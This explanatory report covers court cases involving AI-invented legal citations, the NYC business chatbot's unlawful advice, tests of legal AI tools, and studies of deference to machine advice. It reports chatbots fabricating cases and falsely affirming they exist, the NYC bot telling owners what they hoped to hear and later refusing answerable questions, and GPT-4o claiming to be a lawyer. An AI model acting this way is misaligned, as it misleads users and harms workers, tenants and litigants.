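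### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the claim as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel that sets a two-year limit. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused this limit.

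Schwartz had practised for about 30 years, by his account only in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave him little access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he took for a "super search engine". The judge, Castel (2023), set out Schwartz's prompts in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*. They all asked for support for a conclusion Schwartz had already chosen. The first told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing. ChatGPT replied that the answer depended on the country, then stated that bankruptcy does pause it, and cited no cases. Schwartz next asked for supporting case law, then for specific holdings, then for more cases. Castel writes that "the chatbot complied by making them up".

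The most detailed invention was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a decision of a federal appeals court. It was attributed to three real judges, but its docket number and its citation, 925 F.3d 1339 (volume 925, page 1339 of the Federal Reporter's third series), belong to other cases. The text begins as a widow's wrongful death claim and becomes a claim by a man who missed his flight because of overbooking. It also cites other cases that do not exist. Another invented decision, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as a precedent.

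Schwartz could not appear in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing on 1 March 2023. LoDuca had read it for style but had not looked at any of the cases. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases and that the few they had found did not support Mata's argument. Castel could not find the missing cases either and ordered LoDuca to produce copies, and the lawyers responded by filing excerpts that ChatGPT had written.

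Schwartz asked the chatbot whether *Varghese* was real, and it answered that the case existed and could be found on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial databases of American law. His first affidavit suggested that this answer had deceived him a second time, as the story is often told, but in a later declaration he said he had asked only after the judge threatened sanctions, when he already suspected that the case was fake. He also admitted that he had looked for the full decision himself and failed to find it. A chatbot generates its confirmation of a citation the same way it generated the citation, so the confirmation doesn't verify that the case exists.

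On 22 June 2023 Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them and to write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented decision. He did not object to lawyers using a reliable AI tool, but punished these lawyers and their firm because they stood by the cases after others had questioned them. He wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted the mistake in March. When Schwartz and the firm hired a lawyer to defend them, the first version of that lawyer's brief listed three of the fake cases among its authorities.

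### Ayinde and what lawyers owe

The programmer Simon Willison recalled in 2025 that he had hoped two years earlier that publicity about *Mata* would deter other lawyers, but by then he was linking to a database of such cases (Willison, 2025). In June 2025 two senior English judges dealt with two such cases together, and Sharp (2025) gave the court's judgment in *Ayinde v Haringey*.

In the first case, Frederick Ayinde, who was homeless, wanted a London council to house him while it reviewed its decision about him. His barrister, Sarah Forey, who was still in training, cited five cases that do not exist. One of them, *El Gendi*, had the reference number of a real decision about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the Housing Act "requires" councils to provide accommodation during a review, when the section she cited says that they "may". Searching for the cases would not have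 revealed this second error.

The council's solicitor wrote that he could not find the cases. The law centre representing Ayinde sent a reply, drafted by Forey, that called the problem "cosmetic errors" and declined to explain it. A judge ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. Forey denied using AI and maintained that the legal principles were sound. She compared the false citations to the wrong label on a tin that holds the right product, which Sharp thought missed the point entirely.

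The other case was a claim for £89.4 million against a Qatari bank. Of the 45 citations the court received, 18 were to cases that do not exist. Many of the others did not contain the words attributed to them or had nothing to do with the argument. The client, Hamad Al-Haroun, had done the research with public AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. One of the invented decisions was attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, the judge reading the papers.

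Under Sharp's rule, anyone who uses AI for legal research must check the results against an authoritative source before advising a client or addressing a court. She named the government's database of legislation, the National Archives' collection of judgments, the official Law Reports and the databases of reputable publishers. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's research, as Al-Haroun's solicitor did. Heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners of law firms must take practical steps to make sure their colleagues comply.

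The court listed its powers and when each was likely to be appropriate.

| Power | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Public criticism in a judgment | Seldom enough by itself |
| Order to pay wasted costs | The lawyer acted improperly, unreasonably or negligently and caused the other side expense |
| Striking out the case | Used in May 2025 against a former solicitor who had cited 25 non-existent cases |
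| Referral to the lawyer's regulator | Likely whenever a lawyer puts false citations before a court |
| Contempt of court | The person knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it; up to two years in prison |
| Referral to the police | Deliberate deception meant to interfere with justice; the maximum sentence is life |

Sharp thought Forey had either invented the cases deliberately or used AI and falsely denied it, and that either would be contempt. The court decided not to pursue contempt proceedings, partly because Forey was very junior and her supervision was in question, but warned that other lawyers should not expect the same treatment. It referred her and both solicitors to their regulators.

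On the eve of the hearing, Forey raised a third possibility, that she might have copied an AI summary from the top of a search page without realising what it was. Her lawyers offered no evidence for this and the court gave it little weight. It looks more plausible now, because in 2026 a senior prosecutor, Ravinder Dhillon, cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court, and the Guardian understood that it came from an AI answer to an internet search, according to a blogger's summary (guestposter (2026), in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*). Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation unsatisfactory. Copying from a search page would not have excused Forey, since the duty to check that Sharp described also applies to ordinary web searches.

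Sharp also did not think people could materially reduce the risk by asking the tool not to answer unless it was sure, a popular piece of advice that a tax tribunal had suggested. Such instructions worked badly in the tests of Islamic law, which gives her view some support.

### Orders that rested on nothing

The other side can challenge a false citation in a filing, but if the judge repeats it in an order, it becomes the reason somebody lost. This happened in a Georgia divorce case, which Watkins (2025) reviewed for the state's Court of Appeals in *Shahid v. Esaam*.

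Sufyan Esaam filed for divorce in 2022 and notified his wife, Nimat Shahid, by publication, a method used when the other spouse cannot be found. She had moved to Texas. When she learned of the divorce, she asked the trial court to reopen it, saying he had not made a reasonable effort to find her. The court refused, and its order relied on two cases that do not exist.

The husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, appears to have drafted the order. In many American courts the judge asks the winning side to draft the order and then signs it. Lynch had already cited the same two cases in her written response to the wife's request. If the judge adopted her draft, the invented cases could have ended up in a binding order without anyone at the court using a chatbot. Watkins did not determine who, "or what", had put them there.

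Shahid pointed out the fake cases on appeal. Lynch's brief ignored the point and offered 15 citations, of which 11 were invented or irrelevant. Lynch used one of the invented cases to support a request that Shahid pay the husband's legal fees. The appeals court fined Lynch $2,500, the most it could, cancelled the order and told the trial court to hold a new hearing. Appeals courts normally presume that a trial judge followed the law, and Shahid had no transcript of the hearing to prove otherwise, but the fake cases were enough to overturn that presumption. The order might have stood if her lawyer had missed them.

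In the summer of 2025, two federal judges withdrew their own orders. One was Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey, who had issued an opinion on 30 June in a lawsuit by investors in the drug company CorMedix. A defence lawyer's letter about the opinion arrived three weeks later. ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* reports that, according to the letter, the opinion attributed quotations to the defendants that they had not made and misstated the outcomes of three cases, including the 2024 decision *Dang v. Amarin*.

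Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued a temporary order on 20 July in a teachers' federation's lawsuit against state officials. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties, misquoted a statute, and referred to sworn declarations by four people with no connection to the case. Wingate replaced the order three days later.

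Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Senate's judiciary committee, asked both judges what had happened. Neals (2025) replied that a law student working as an intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the rules of his office and the student's university. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to draft from public documents in the case. Both judges said that their offices normally put drafts through several reviews, including software that checks citations, and that in each case an early draft had gone onto the public record without them.

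That explains why no reviewer caught the errors but not how an unreviewed draft became an order. The Washington Times (2025) reports that both judges signed the rulings. If so, the judges were the last check, and they failed as LoDuca did in Mata's case, by signing a colleague's work on trust.

Neals has since strengthened his review process and put in writing his ban on using generative AI for research or drafting, which he had previously given only verbally. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft independently, and his staff print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it. The printing rule is a good one because it exposes cases that do not exist. It would not have caught the four strangers' declarations, which were errors about the evidence, so he depends on the second clerk to catch those. Neals's ban is simpler but less reliable, since the intern had already broken two bans.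 Other judges and some law professors thought Neals had drawn the wrong lesson and argued for embracing the technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025).

The judges in these cases wrote letters, while the lawyers paid fines and had to answer to their regulators. Bruce Green, who teaches legal ethics at Fordham, pointed out that judges can also be sanctioned for such errors, because their ethics rules require competence and diligence.

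### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the standard list of court cases involving AI hallucinations. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Mata's case was not the first, since an Australian appeal court had already found fictitious authorities in a self-represented man's appeal in May 2023.

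Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a case if a court or tribunal discussed the use of AI in more than passing and found, or implied, that someone had relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, though Charlotin uses his own judgment to include some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Each entry separates invented cases from misrepresented ones, and the entry for Mata's case lists ten invented cases and seven misrepresented ones.

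A filing appears on the list only if somebody checked it, a judge wrote about the result, and Charlotin found the decision. Nobody knows how many filings contain AI text, so the count cannot be turned into a rate. The list can also grow faster when false filings become less common, as it would if courts noticed 10 of 100 one year and 40 of 50 the next. Of the 2,184 cases listed on 10 October, 1,492 were American, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal software company. Charlotin told Robert that American court records are easier to get, so this share is weak evidence that Americans are more careless.

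Charlotin's quarterly counts fell during 2026, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He credits better models, which is probably part of the explanation, but the latest quarters are also the least complete. His list grew by 879 cases between 17 May and 23 November, more than the quarterly figures would suggest for that period, so he was probably still finding older decisions. The fall may also partly reflect a shift from invented cases to misattributed ones, which are harder to spot.

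British counts vary with what they include. *England and Wales Courts* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026. The barrister Matthew Lee's running list, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), had reached 100 for the United Kingdom a month earlier, but it includes suspected cases. The Bureau also counted other problems with AI. In one case, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked for the statement most likely to make a judge weep and secure the highest sentence.

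Charlotin does not think hallucinations are a major problem for the courts, "all things considered". His view deserves some weight because he has developed software that checks references for hallucinations and would gain if people were more worried. The total is small compared with the number of cases that courts hear, but that is less reassuring for the people involved, since each entry is a court's finding about an actual case.

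Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, whom Willison quotes, analysed the list in October 2025 and found that people representing themselves accounted for most of the American cases. She blamed the cost of lawyers, which leaves people to rely on free or cheap AI tools. Lawyers and people without one both usually got the invented cases from ordinary chatbots, according to Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

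In an English tax case in 2023, a Mrs Harber appealed against a penalty and cited nine decisions in which other taxpayers had won, supplied by a friend in a solicitor's office. None was genuine. When the tribunal asked whether they came from an AI system, she said it was possible but could not see that it mattered, since there must have been other such cases. She had not known that the tribunal publishes its decisions on a free website, whereas Sharp's duty to check was written for people who know where to look up cases.

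People who use a chatbot as a lawyer may also lose the confidentiality they would have with a lawyer. i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026) reports that a federal court in New York has ruled that conversations with chatbots are not privileged, so an opponent may be able to demand them.

### A test of the lawyers' own tools

Legal publishers sell AI research tools that retrieve real cases before they answer. Such a tool might have kept Schwartz from citing invented cases. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A Stanford team led by Varun Magesh tested three of these tools in 2024 and published the results in a journal in 2025.

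The researchers asked just over 200 questions. Some were ordinary research questions, some depended on the law of a particular state or a recent change in the law, some asked for simple facts, and some contained a false assumption. One of these asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage case, though she was in the majority. The researchers judged whether each answer was correct and whether the cited source supported it. An answer counted as hallucinated if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. A refusal, or a correct answer with no source, counted as incomplete.

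By this measure, Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and answered 65% accurately. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, hallucinated on about 33% and answered 42% accurately. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, hallucinated on about 17%, but more than 60% of its answers were incomplete. GPT-4, a general model without a legal library, hallucinated on 43%.

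Retrieval makes a wholly fictitious case unlikely, and the typical failure counted in these rates was a real document that the tool had misread or that a later decision had overruled. Ansari had the same problem with its trusted library of Islamic texts.

Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests, on questions like those its customers ask, found about 90% of answers accurate. Both figures could be right. The Stanford questions were deliberately hard, so they better show where the tools fail than how they perform on an average working day. Outsiders could not inspect the company's test. LexisNexis said that its promise covered only the linked citations. That defence is accurate but narrow, because a link proves only that a case exists. beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) reports that Charlotin has since tracked how vendors describe their products,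 and that most overclaimed and later backed away, at least implicitly.

These figures are for models that are now several generations old. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared three newer legal products and ChatGPT on legal research. All four scored in the seventies out of 100, slightly higher than a group of lawyers, and ChatGPT did about as well as the specialist products. None of the tools Magesh tested took part. Human research contains errors too, though lawyers rarely make up cases.

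### What courts now require

Courts have mostly applied existing rules to invented case law. American federal lawyers already had to make a reasonable inquiry before signing a filing, the rule Castel used, and English lawyers already had a duty not to mislead the court. Penalties have varied. In a recent Massachusetts insurance dispute, a federal judge barred a California lawyer from the case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs after false citations appeared in three filings, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

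Rules for judges are newer. The American federal courts issued interim guidance on 31 July 2025, eleven days after Wingate's faulty order. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* describes it as general suggestions under which judges may experiment with AI and should consider whether to disclose its use. The guidance did not require a check like Wingate's printed cases, so each judge could be as strict as Neals or much less so.

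The English judiciary's guidance on AI, issued in December 2023 and updated in April 2025, tells judges to check anything an AI tool provides, keep confidential information out of public tools, and expect invented cases. It describes AI as a poor way to find new information that a judge cannot verify, but says it may be useful as a reminder of material the judge would recognise as correct. Rabbi Harel similarly permits using AI to find sources only if the user can tell when the answer is wrong.

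Sharp concluded in 2025 that guidance was not enough, since Al-Haroun's solicitor and Forey had ignored the plentiful guidance that already existed. The cases of 2026 suggest that her own warning was not enough either. An easier remedy might be to require everyone who cites a case to attach it or link to it, as Wingate now requires of his clerks. This would catch most invented cases before a judge read them, and people like Mrs Harber would learn where to find real ones. The rule would not catch a real case that a chatbot had misread, but it would give the opponent and the judge the text.

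All these safeguards begin when a document reaches a court. When someone asks a chatbot what the law requires and follows its answer, as a shopkeeper might with New York City's official chatbot for business owners, no opponent checks that answer.

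## New York City's chatbot for business owners

New York City announced its chatbot on 16 October 2023, in the same press release as its plan for using AI responsibly. The bot was part of MyCity, a project to put the city's services on one website, and ran on Microsoft's AI service. In *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023), the New York City Mayor's Office promised "actionable and trusted information" from more than 2,000 official web pages and articles. The topics included complying with regulations and avoiding fines, where a wrong answer can lead a business to break the law.

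### What the bot got wrong

The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, asked the bot questions that a shopkeeper, employer or landlord might have, and published the results on 29 March 2024 in *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*. The table shows the three errors that drew the most attention.

| Question | Bot's answer | Law in New York City |
|---|---|---|
| Can I take a cut of my workers' tips? | Yes | State law forbids it |
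| Can my restaurant refuse cash? | Yes, no rule requires businesses to take it | Shops and restaurants have had to accept cash since November 2020 |
| Do I have to accept tenants with housing vouchers? | No | Landlords have had to accept them since 2008, with a minor exception |

New York State's labour law, published by the State Senate as *Gratuities*, bars employers from demanding or accepting any part of a worker's tips, directly or indirectly. Employers can sometimes pay a lower basic wage by counting tips towards the minimum wage, but the tips still belong to the worker.

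The cash rule exempts telephone, mail and internet sales, as well as shops with a machine that converts cash to a prepaid card, as the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection explains in *Prohibition of Cashless Establishments*. The fine is up to $1,000 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, according to the law firm Littler.

Housing vouchers are government subsidies that pay part of a low-income tenant's rent. About 123,000 households in the city use the federal scheme, Section 8, and more than 60,000 use the city's own (Brand, 2026, *New York’s highest court upholds key protection for low-income renters*). Landlords may refuse vouchers only in some small buildings where they or their family live.

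The voucher rule later became harder to state accurately. In March 2026 an appeals court held that a similar state law was unconstitutional because it forced landlords to accept Section 8 and the inspections that come with it. *Landlords Aim To Further Dent Protections for Housing Voucher Holders* (City Limits, 2026) reported that by August landlords were also challenging the city's law. The state's highest court reversed the March ruling on 23 November. The bot's answer was wrong in 2024, but a good answer in the summer of 2026 would have had to mention the March ruling, which could not have appeared on an official page written a year earlier.

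Rosalind Black, the housing director at Legal Services NYC, a legal aid charity, tried the bot. It told her that a landlord could lock out a tenant and charge any rent. In fact, landlords may not lock out anyone who has lived in a home for 30 days, and many of the city's flats are rent-stabilised. The Markup also got wrong answers about changes to work schedules and about hiding the price of funeral services, and it found similar errors in other languages.

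The Markup did not count right and wrong answers across a fixed set of questions, so its investigation gives no error rate. The closest it comes is the voucher question, which ten staff members asked separately. All ten got the wrong answer, though one reporter had earlier got the right one, and Quartz, a business news site, also got it right. This inconsistency makes the bot hard to check, because an official who asks a question once and gets a correct answer may conclude that nothing is wrong.

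### How a correct page led to an unlawful answer

Boing Boing's *New York City's AI chatbot advises businesses to steal tips from workers* (2024) reproduces the chatbot's whole reply about tips. The reply began with "Yes" and cited the city's page on payroll and tip reporting for two rules: employees who receive $20 or more a month in tips must report them to their employer, and employers must report those tips in turn. The chatbot wrongly concluded from these rules that "you are allowed to take a portion of your worker's tips", and it linked to the page.

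Both rules are real, but they exist for tax reasons and don't affect who owns the tips. Employers need to know how much workers received in tips to calculate payroll taxes, according to the IRS, the American tax authority.

The city published little about how the bot worked, but a system that retrieves official pages could have gone wrong like this:

1. The software looked for pages that resembled the question. A page about employers, workers and tips was a close match, even though it did not address the question.
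2. The rule that did answer the question is in state law. A city page about reporting tips has no reason to repeat it, so the model may never have received it.
3. The model had to answer a yes-or-no question from a page that supported neither answer. Its training inclines it to agree with the user, and the owner was plainly hoping for a yes.
4. Having written "Yes", the model continued with text that fitted. The word "therefore" connected two true statements about reporting to a false one about ownership.
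5. The software attached the link, which was genuine.

The model may also have confused taking tips with taking a "tip credit", which means counting tips towards the minimum wage and is often legal.

The bot needed a check on whether the page supported its conclusion, and an instruction to say it had found no rule on the subject if the page did not. Checking that the page existed would not have caught this error, nor would comparing the two tax rules with the page. The city could also have had lawyers write answers to the hundred or so questions owners ask most often, and had the bot copy them.

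The answer about cash probably failed in a similar way. The city told visitors that the bot used information published by its Department of Small Business Services, but the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the cash rule. If the rule was missing from the bot's library, the model wrongly inferred that none existed. Magisterium AI once made a similar error when it concluded that women could become deacons.

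All the reported errors about tips, cash and vouchers favoured the person asking. As with the yoga rulings, this is only weak evidence of a lenient bias, because The Markup asked about things that the law forbids or requires.

### The mayor's defence

Mayor Eric Adams kept the bot online. He acknowledged that it was "wrong in some areas", according to TechRadar's *Faulty AI that told people to break the law*, but argued that technology has to go into the real world to "iron out the kinks". His chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared the bot to the driving directions website MapQuest in its early days. A spokesperson for the city's technology office said that the bot had already given thousands of people timely, accurate answers.

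The comparison with MapQuest is weak, because a driver who gets bad directions soon notices. An employer who takes a share of the tips on the chatbot's advice doesn't find out it was wrong until a worker complains or an inspector calls, possibly years later. The city could also have found these errors without testing the chatbot on the public, since reporters found them by typing in ordinary questions.

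Within days of the investigation, the city changed the notice on the bot's page. The city had described the bot as "trained to provide you official NYC Business information", with a small note that it might occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content. In the new notice, the city called the bot a beta product, meaning one still being tested. It asked users to check the bot's answers against the links provided or the city's business site, and told them not to use its responses "as legal or professional advice".

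The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports a retest on 2 April, after the city had changed the web page around the bot. The bot said yes when asked whether people could use it for professional business advice, so the city had apparently not changed the model's instructions. The bot's answers were also changing. A tenants' lawyer had asked whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if a landlord fails to make repairs, and got an unqualified no. When The Markup asked the same question twice, it got two different replies, one with a reminder that the bot was not a lawyer. Two days later, Reuters still got the wrong answer about cash.

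The advice to check the links would not have helped the owner who asked about tips. The bot linked to the page on tip reporting, which does not discuss whether an employer may keep tips. An owner who read it would have found the two rules the bot cited and nothing that contradicted its conclusion. The Markup also found that the bot often gave no links.

Muhammadiyah's notice that its chatbot's answers are not official fatwas has a similar weakness, but New York's notice contradicted its chatbot's purpose. The city launched the chatbot to help owners comply with the law and avoid fines, and owners cannot use it for that without treating its answers as legal advice.

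### The audit, and the end of the bot

The city later limited the questions the bot would answer, according to The Markup, and in March 2025 extended it from business matters to city services in general. The most thorough later check was *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), by the New York City Comptroller, an elected official who audits city agencies. It covered the whole MyCity project, which had cost more than $100 million.

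By then the bot was refusing questions that it should have answered. Of 48 questions that the technology office said the bot should have handled, the bot failed to answer 23, including one asking who the mayor was. It told the auditors that it had no information on business rubbish disposal because it knew only about city government, then gave a detailed answer when they asked again. It could not help with "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but could when the auditors wrote "5 year old kid". People who write English as a second language would run into this sensitivity to wording more often.

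The technology office replied that the bot was more than 95% accurate, but the auditors found that the office had left some questions out of its calculation. With every question counted, accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%. Users asked about 2,200 questions in July and August together. If half of them came in August, between 80 and 170 questions that month did not get an accurate answer.

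The auditors and the office also disagreed about user ratings. Of the 70 people who rated an answer, 50 rated it negatively. The auditors reported this as 71% negative, while the office divided the 50 negative ratings by the total number of answers and got about 2%. Neither figure measures legal accuracy. People who rate answers are often annoyed, and most users cannot tell when an answer misstates the law. For example, the employer who was wrongly told he could keep some of the tips would probably have rated that answer positively.

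The auditors recommended structured testing to find the bot's flaws. The office said it already did this but supplied only a one-page summary of a 2023 test. It also had no plans to remove the bot's beta label, which had been used to excuse early mistakes.

Zohran Mamdani, who succeeded Adams as mayor in January 2026, said that month that he would close the bot, which he called "functionally unusable". According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), a member of his transition team had seen the news coverage and suggested cutting the bot to save money. Mamdani put its cost at around half a million dollars and admitted that saving this would do little to close a $12 billion budget gap. By 4 February the city had taken the bot down, with a message that its "beta test has ended".

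### Who would have paid

The Markup could not establish whether anyone had acted on the bot's wrong answers. If business owners had, the first people harmed would have been people who never used it. If a café owner took a tenth of the tips from four waiters who each received $300 a week, the waiters would together lose $120 a week, or $6,240 a year. A family whose housing voucher was refused would lose the flat, and a customer without a bank account would have to eat somewhere that accepted cash.

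An owner who followed the chatbot's illegal advice could also be penalized when the city enforced the law. PYMNTS reported that the city had fined 23 businesses for refusing cash, including the ice cream chain Van Leeuwen, which was fined $12,750. The New York City Commission on Human Rights can fine landlords who refuse housing vouchers and order them to pay damages to the tenants.

The city's name made these outcomes more likely. Owners can check a doubtful answer from ChatGPT with the city, but they have little reason to check an answer from the city's own bot. Magisterium AI implied an authority that its makers lacked, whereas the city does enforce the rules on cash and vouchers, so a sensible person would expect it to know them. Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small businesses, said at a panel in March 2024 that government could not risk losing people's trust "even one time".

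### Whether the bot's advice would excuse anyone

Kim was referring to a case in which Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about refunds for bereaved travellers, and a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay. "That can't happen to government," Kim said, meaning that a city had to avoid such errors. New York law also makes it very hard to hold a government to its mistakes.

The owner would most naturally argue estoppel, a doctrine that can stop someone from going back on a statement that another person has relied on. New York courts rarely apply it against public bodies. In the 1980s a developer put up a tower near Park Avenue under a permit the city had issued by mistake. In *Parkview Associates v. City of New York*, Bellacosa (1988) wrote for the state's highest court that the city could still enforce its height limit, and the developer eventually had to remove twelve floors. If a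 formal permit does not bind the city, a chatbot's reply is unlikely to bind it either.

Courts have treated informal advice the same way. In a 2014 case summarised by the New York Appellate Digest, an environmental group claimed that a state official had given it the wrong deadline for challenging a permit. The court held that such advice was not enough, even if the official had given it.

A mistake about the law is normally no defence to a criminal charge in New York, but the New York State Senate's text of the penal code makes an exception for someone who relied on an official interpretation from the body responsible for administering or enforcing that law. This exception could matter to a landlord who followed the bot's advice on lockouts, since unlawful eviction is a crime in New York City. The landlord's best evidence would be the city's original description of the bot as a source of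 official information.

He would still have to show that a sentence no official had read was "officially made or issued", and that it came from the body in charge of eviction law. The Department of Small Business Services is not that body. The notice added in April 2024 would weaken his case further. Courts also read the exception narrowly. In *People v. Marrero* (1987), the state's highest court denied it to a federal prison officer who had misread the gun law as allowing him to carry a pistol.

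The exception would not protect business owners who relied on most of the bot's other errors, because it applies only to criminal liability. The fines for refusing cash are civil penalties, and a waiter's claim to his tips does not depend on what his employer believed.

Lawyers face sanctions if they fail to check a chatbot's citations, but they have the training and databases to check them. New York City offered its chatbot to business owners who had neither, and left them at risk of being penalized for relying on its mistakes. The city could have promised to waive a first fine for any owner who showed that the chatbot had misled them. Owners would still have needed a screenshot, because the chatbot might answer differently the next day and the city deleted most chat data within 30 days.

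## Whether people defer to machine advice: experiments

A chatbot's wrong answer does harm only if somebody acts on it. Psychologists have tested how readily people accept advice from machines, and their results seem to conflict. Worshippers found a robot preacher less credible than a human one, but people who read legal or moral advice from ChatGPT took it about as seriously as advice from a person, and sometimes more seriously.

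### Robot preachers

Since 2019 a robot called Mindar, which looks like the Buddhist deity of mercy, has preached at Kodaiji, a 400-year-old temple in Kyoto. Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, surveyed 398 visitors who had just heard either Mindar or a human preacher in an adjacent building. Each visitor received 1,000 yen (about $8) and could donate any part of it to the temple. Of those who had heard the robot, 68% donated, compared with 80% of those who had heard a person. Visitors also rated the preacher's credibility, including whether the preacher believed the sermon and was a good religious role model. The human preacher scored 3.51 out of 5 and Mindar scored 3.12.

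The researchers could not choose who heard which preacher, and only 39% of Mindar's audience believed in God, compared with 62% of the other audience. The difference in donations remained after the researchers adjusted for belief and earlier gifts, but the two preachers also gave different sermons.

The robot made a clear difference only among visitors who thought highly of human preachers; those who rated them low were about as likely to donate after either sermon. People who already distrust clergy may therefore think they lose little by asking a machine. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) makes that argument in its title. Its participants chose whom to consult in 30 situations, and the options included a chatbot and a priest.

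A study at a Taoist temple in Singapore was better controlled. Jackson and colleagues randomly chose the days on which a robot would preach, and the robot and the human preacher delivered the same text. The 239 visitors each received five Singapore dollars. Those who heard the robot gave back about a quarter less than those who heard the human, and they were less willing to hand out the temple's flyers. On a five-point scale, they rated the preacher more than a point lower and the temple 0.8 of a point lower. The study lasted only two weeks and everyone who came on a given day heard the same preacher, so a few unusual days could have affected the result.

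In the last study, 274 American Christians read a sermon online that Jackson had written. Half of them believed that an AI program had written it, and the other half believed that a preacher had.

| Rating out of 10 | Readers told "AI" | Readers told "preacher" |
|---|---|---|
| The author can think and feel | 3.28 | 8.57 |
| The author is credible | 4.40 | 7.55 |
| My own religious commitment, if I heard this at my church | 5.41 | 6.41 |

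Readers who thought a machine had written the sermon rated its author more than three points less credible, but their own commitment was only one point lower, so the sermon still had much of its effect on them.

Jackson and colleagues attribute the loss of credibility to the robot having no beliefs and nothing to sacrifice, whereas a celibate priest's sacrifice shows that he believes what he preaches. Rabbi Harel similarly argues that a posek must fear giving a wrong answer. But a sermon asks people to be better, while a ruling tells one person what to do, so a visitor who gives less to a temple with a robot might still ask a chatbot whether she may eat a certain food.

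### Legal advice with the author hidden

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing rulings. They wrote 18 legal questions about traffic, planning and property, based on real ones from a British internet forum. GPT-4o and a lawyer specialising in the subject answered each question. Members of the public rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each answer. Only some knew whether a lawyer or a language model had written it.

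| Group | Language model's advice | Lawyer's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, author hidden (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Experiment 1, author named (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Experiment 2, author hidden (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |

People who did not know whether a lawyer or a language model had written the advice slightly preferred the model's, and the second experiment confirmed this. Among people who knew the author, the difference was not statistically significant. The model scored no lower among people who knew its advice came from a model, so the label seems to have raised the lawyers' scores.

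In a third experiment, 110 other people guessed who had written each answer. Given one answer of each kind, they would have identified the lawyer's about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so most readers could not reliably tell the two apart.

Schneiders and colleagues did not check whether the advice was correct. One person asked about a council that had refused a coloured metal fence and insisted on plain timber. GPT-4o accepted the council's position and advised complying. The lawyer explained that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, and that rules on colour and material apply only in special cases, such as conservation areas. A homeowner who read only GPT-4o's answer would have had no reason to question the council.

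The reasons for the preference are uncertain. GPT-4o's answers were shorter, averaging 124 words against 170, but they scored as harder to read, and people may mistake difficult language for expertise. Three of its 18 answers also began with words such as "As a lawyer", which the researchers removed only for the guessing experiment. These openings cannot explain the whole preference in the first experiment, because each participant saw one or two of them on average, and those answers would have needed scores above the top of the scale to produce the gap. Still, the model claimed a profession that nobody had given it, much as Father Justin claimed to be a priest.

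### Moral advice that changed between conversations

In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, 2023). It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers kept three answers on each side and showed each participant one of them before asking about one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the first, a person can switch a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five. In the second, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Half the participants learned that the advice came from an AI chatbot, and the other half believed it came from a "moral advisor".

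The advice shifted people's judgments in both the switch and bridge versions, whether they thought it came from ChatGPT or a human. Krügel and colleagues conclude that naming ChatGPT made almost no difference. That seems right for the switch, but for the bridge, advice attributed to a human had a noticeably larger effect, and the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). Naming ChatGPT may have weakened the advice's influence a little there, but it did not eliminate it.

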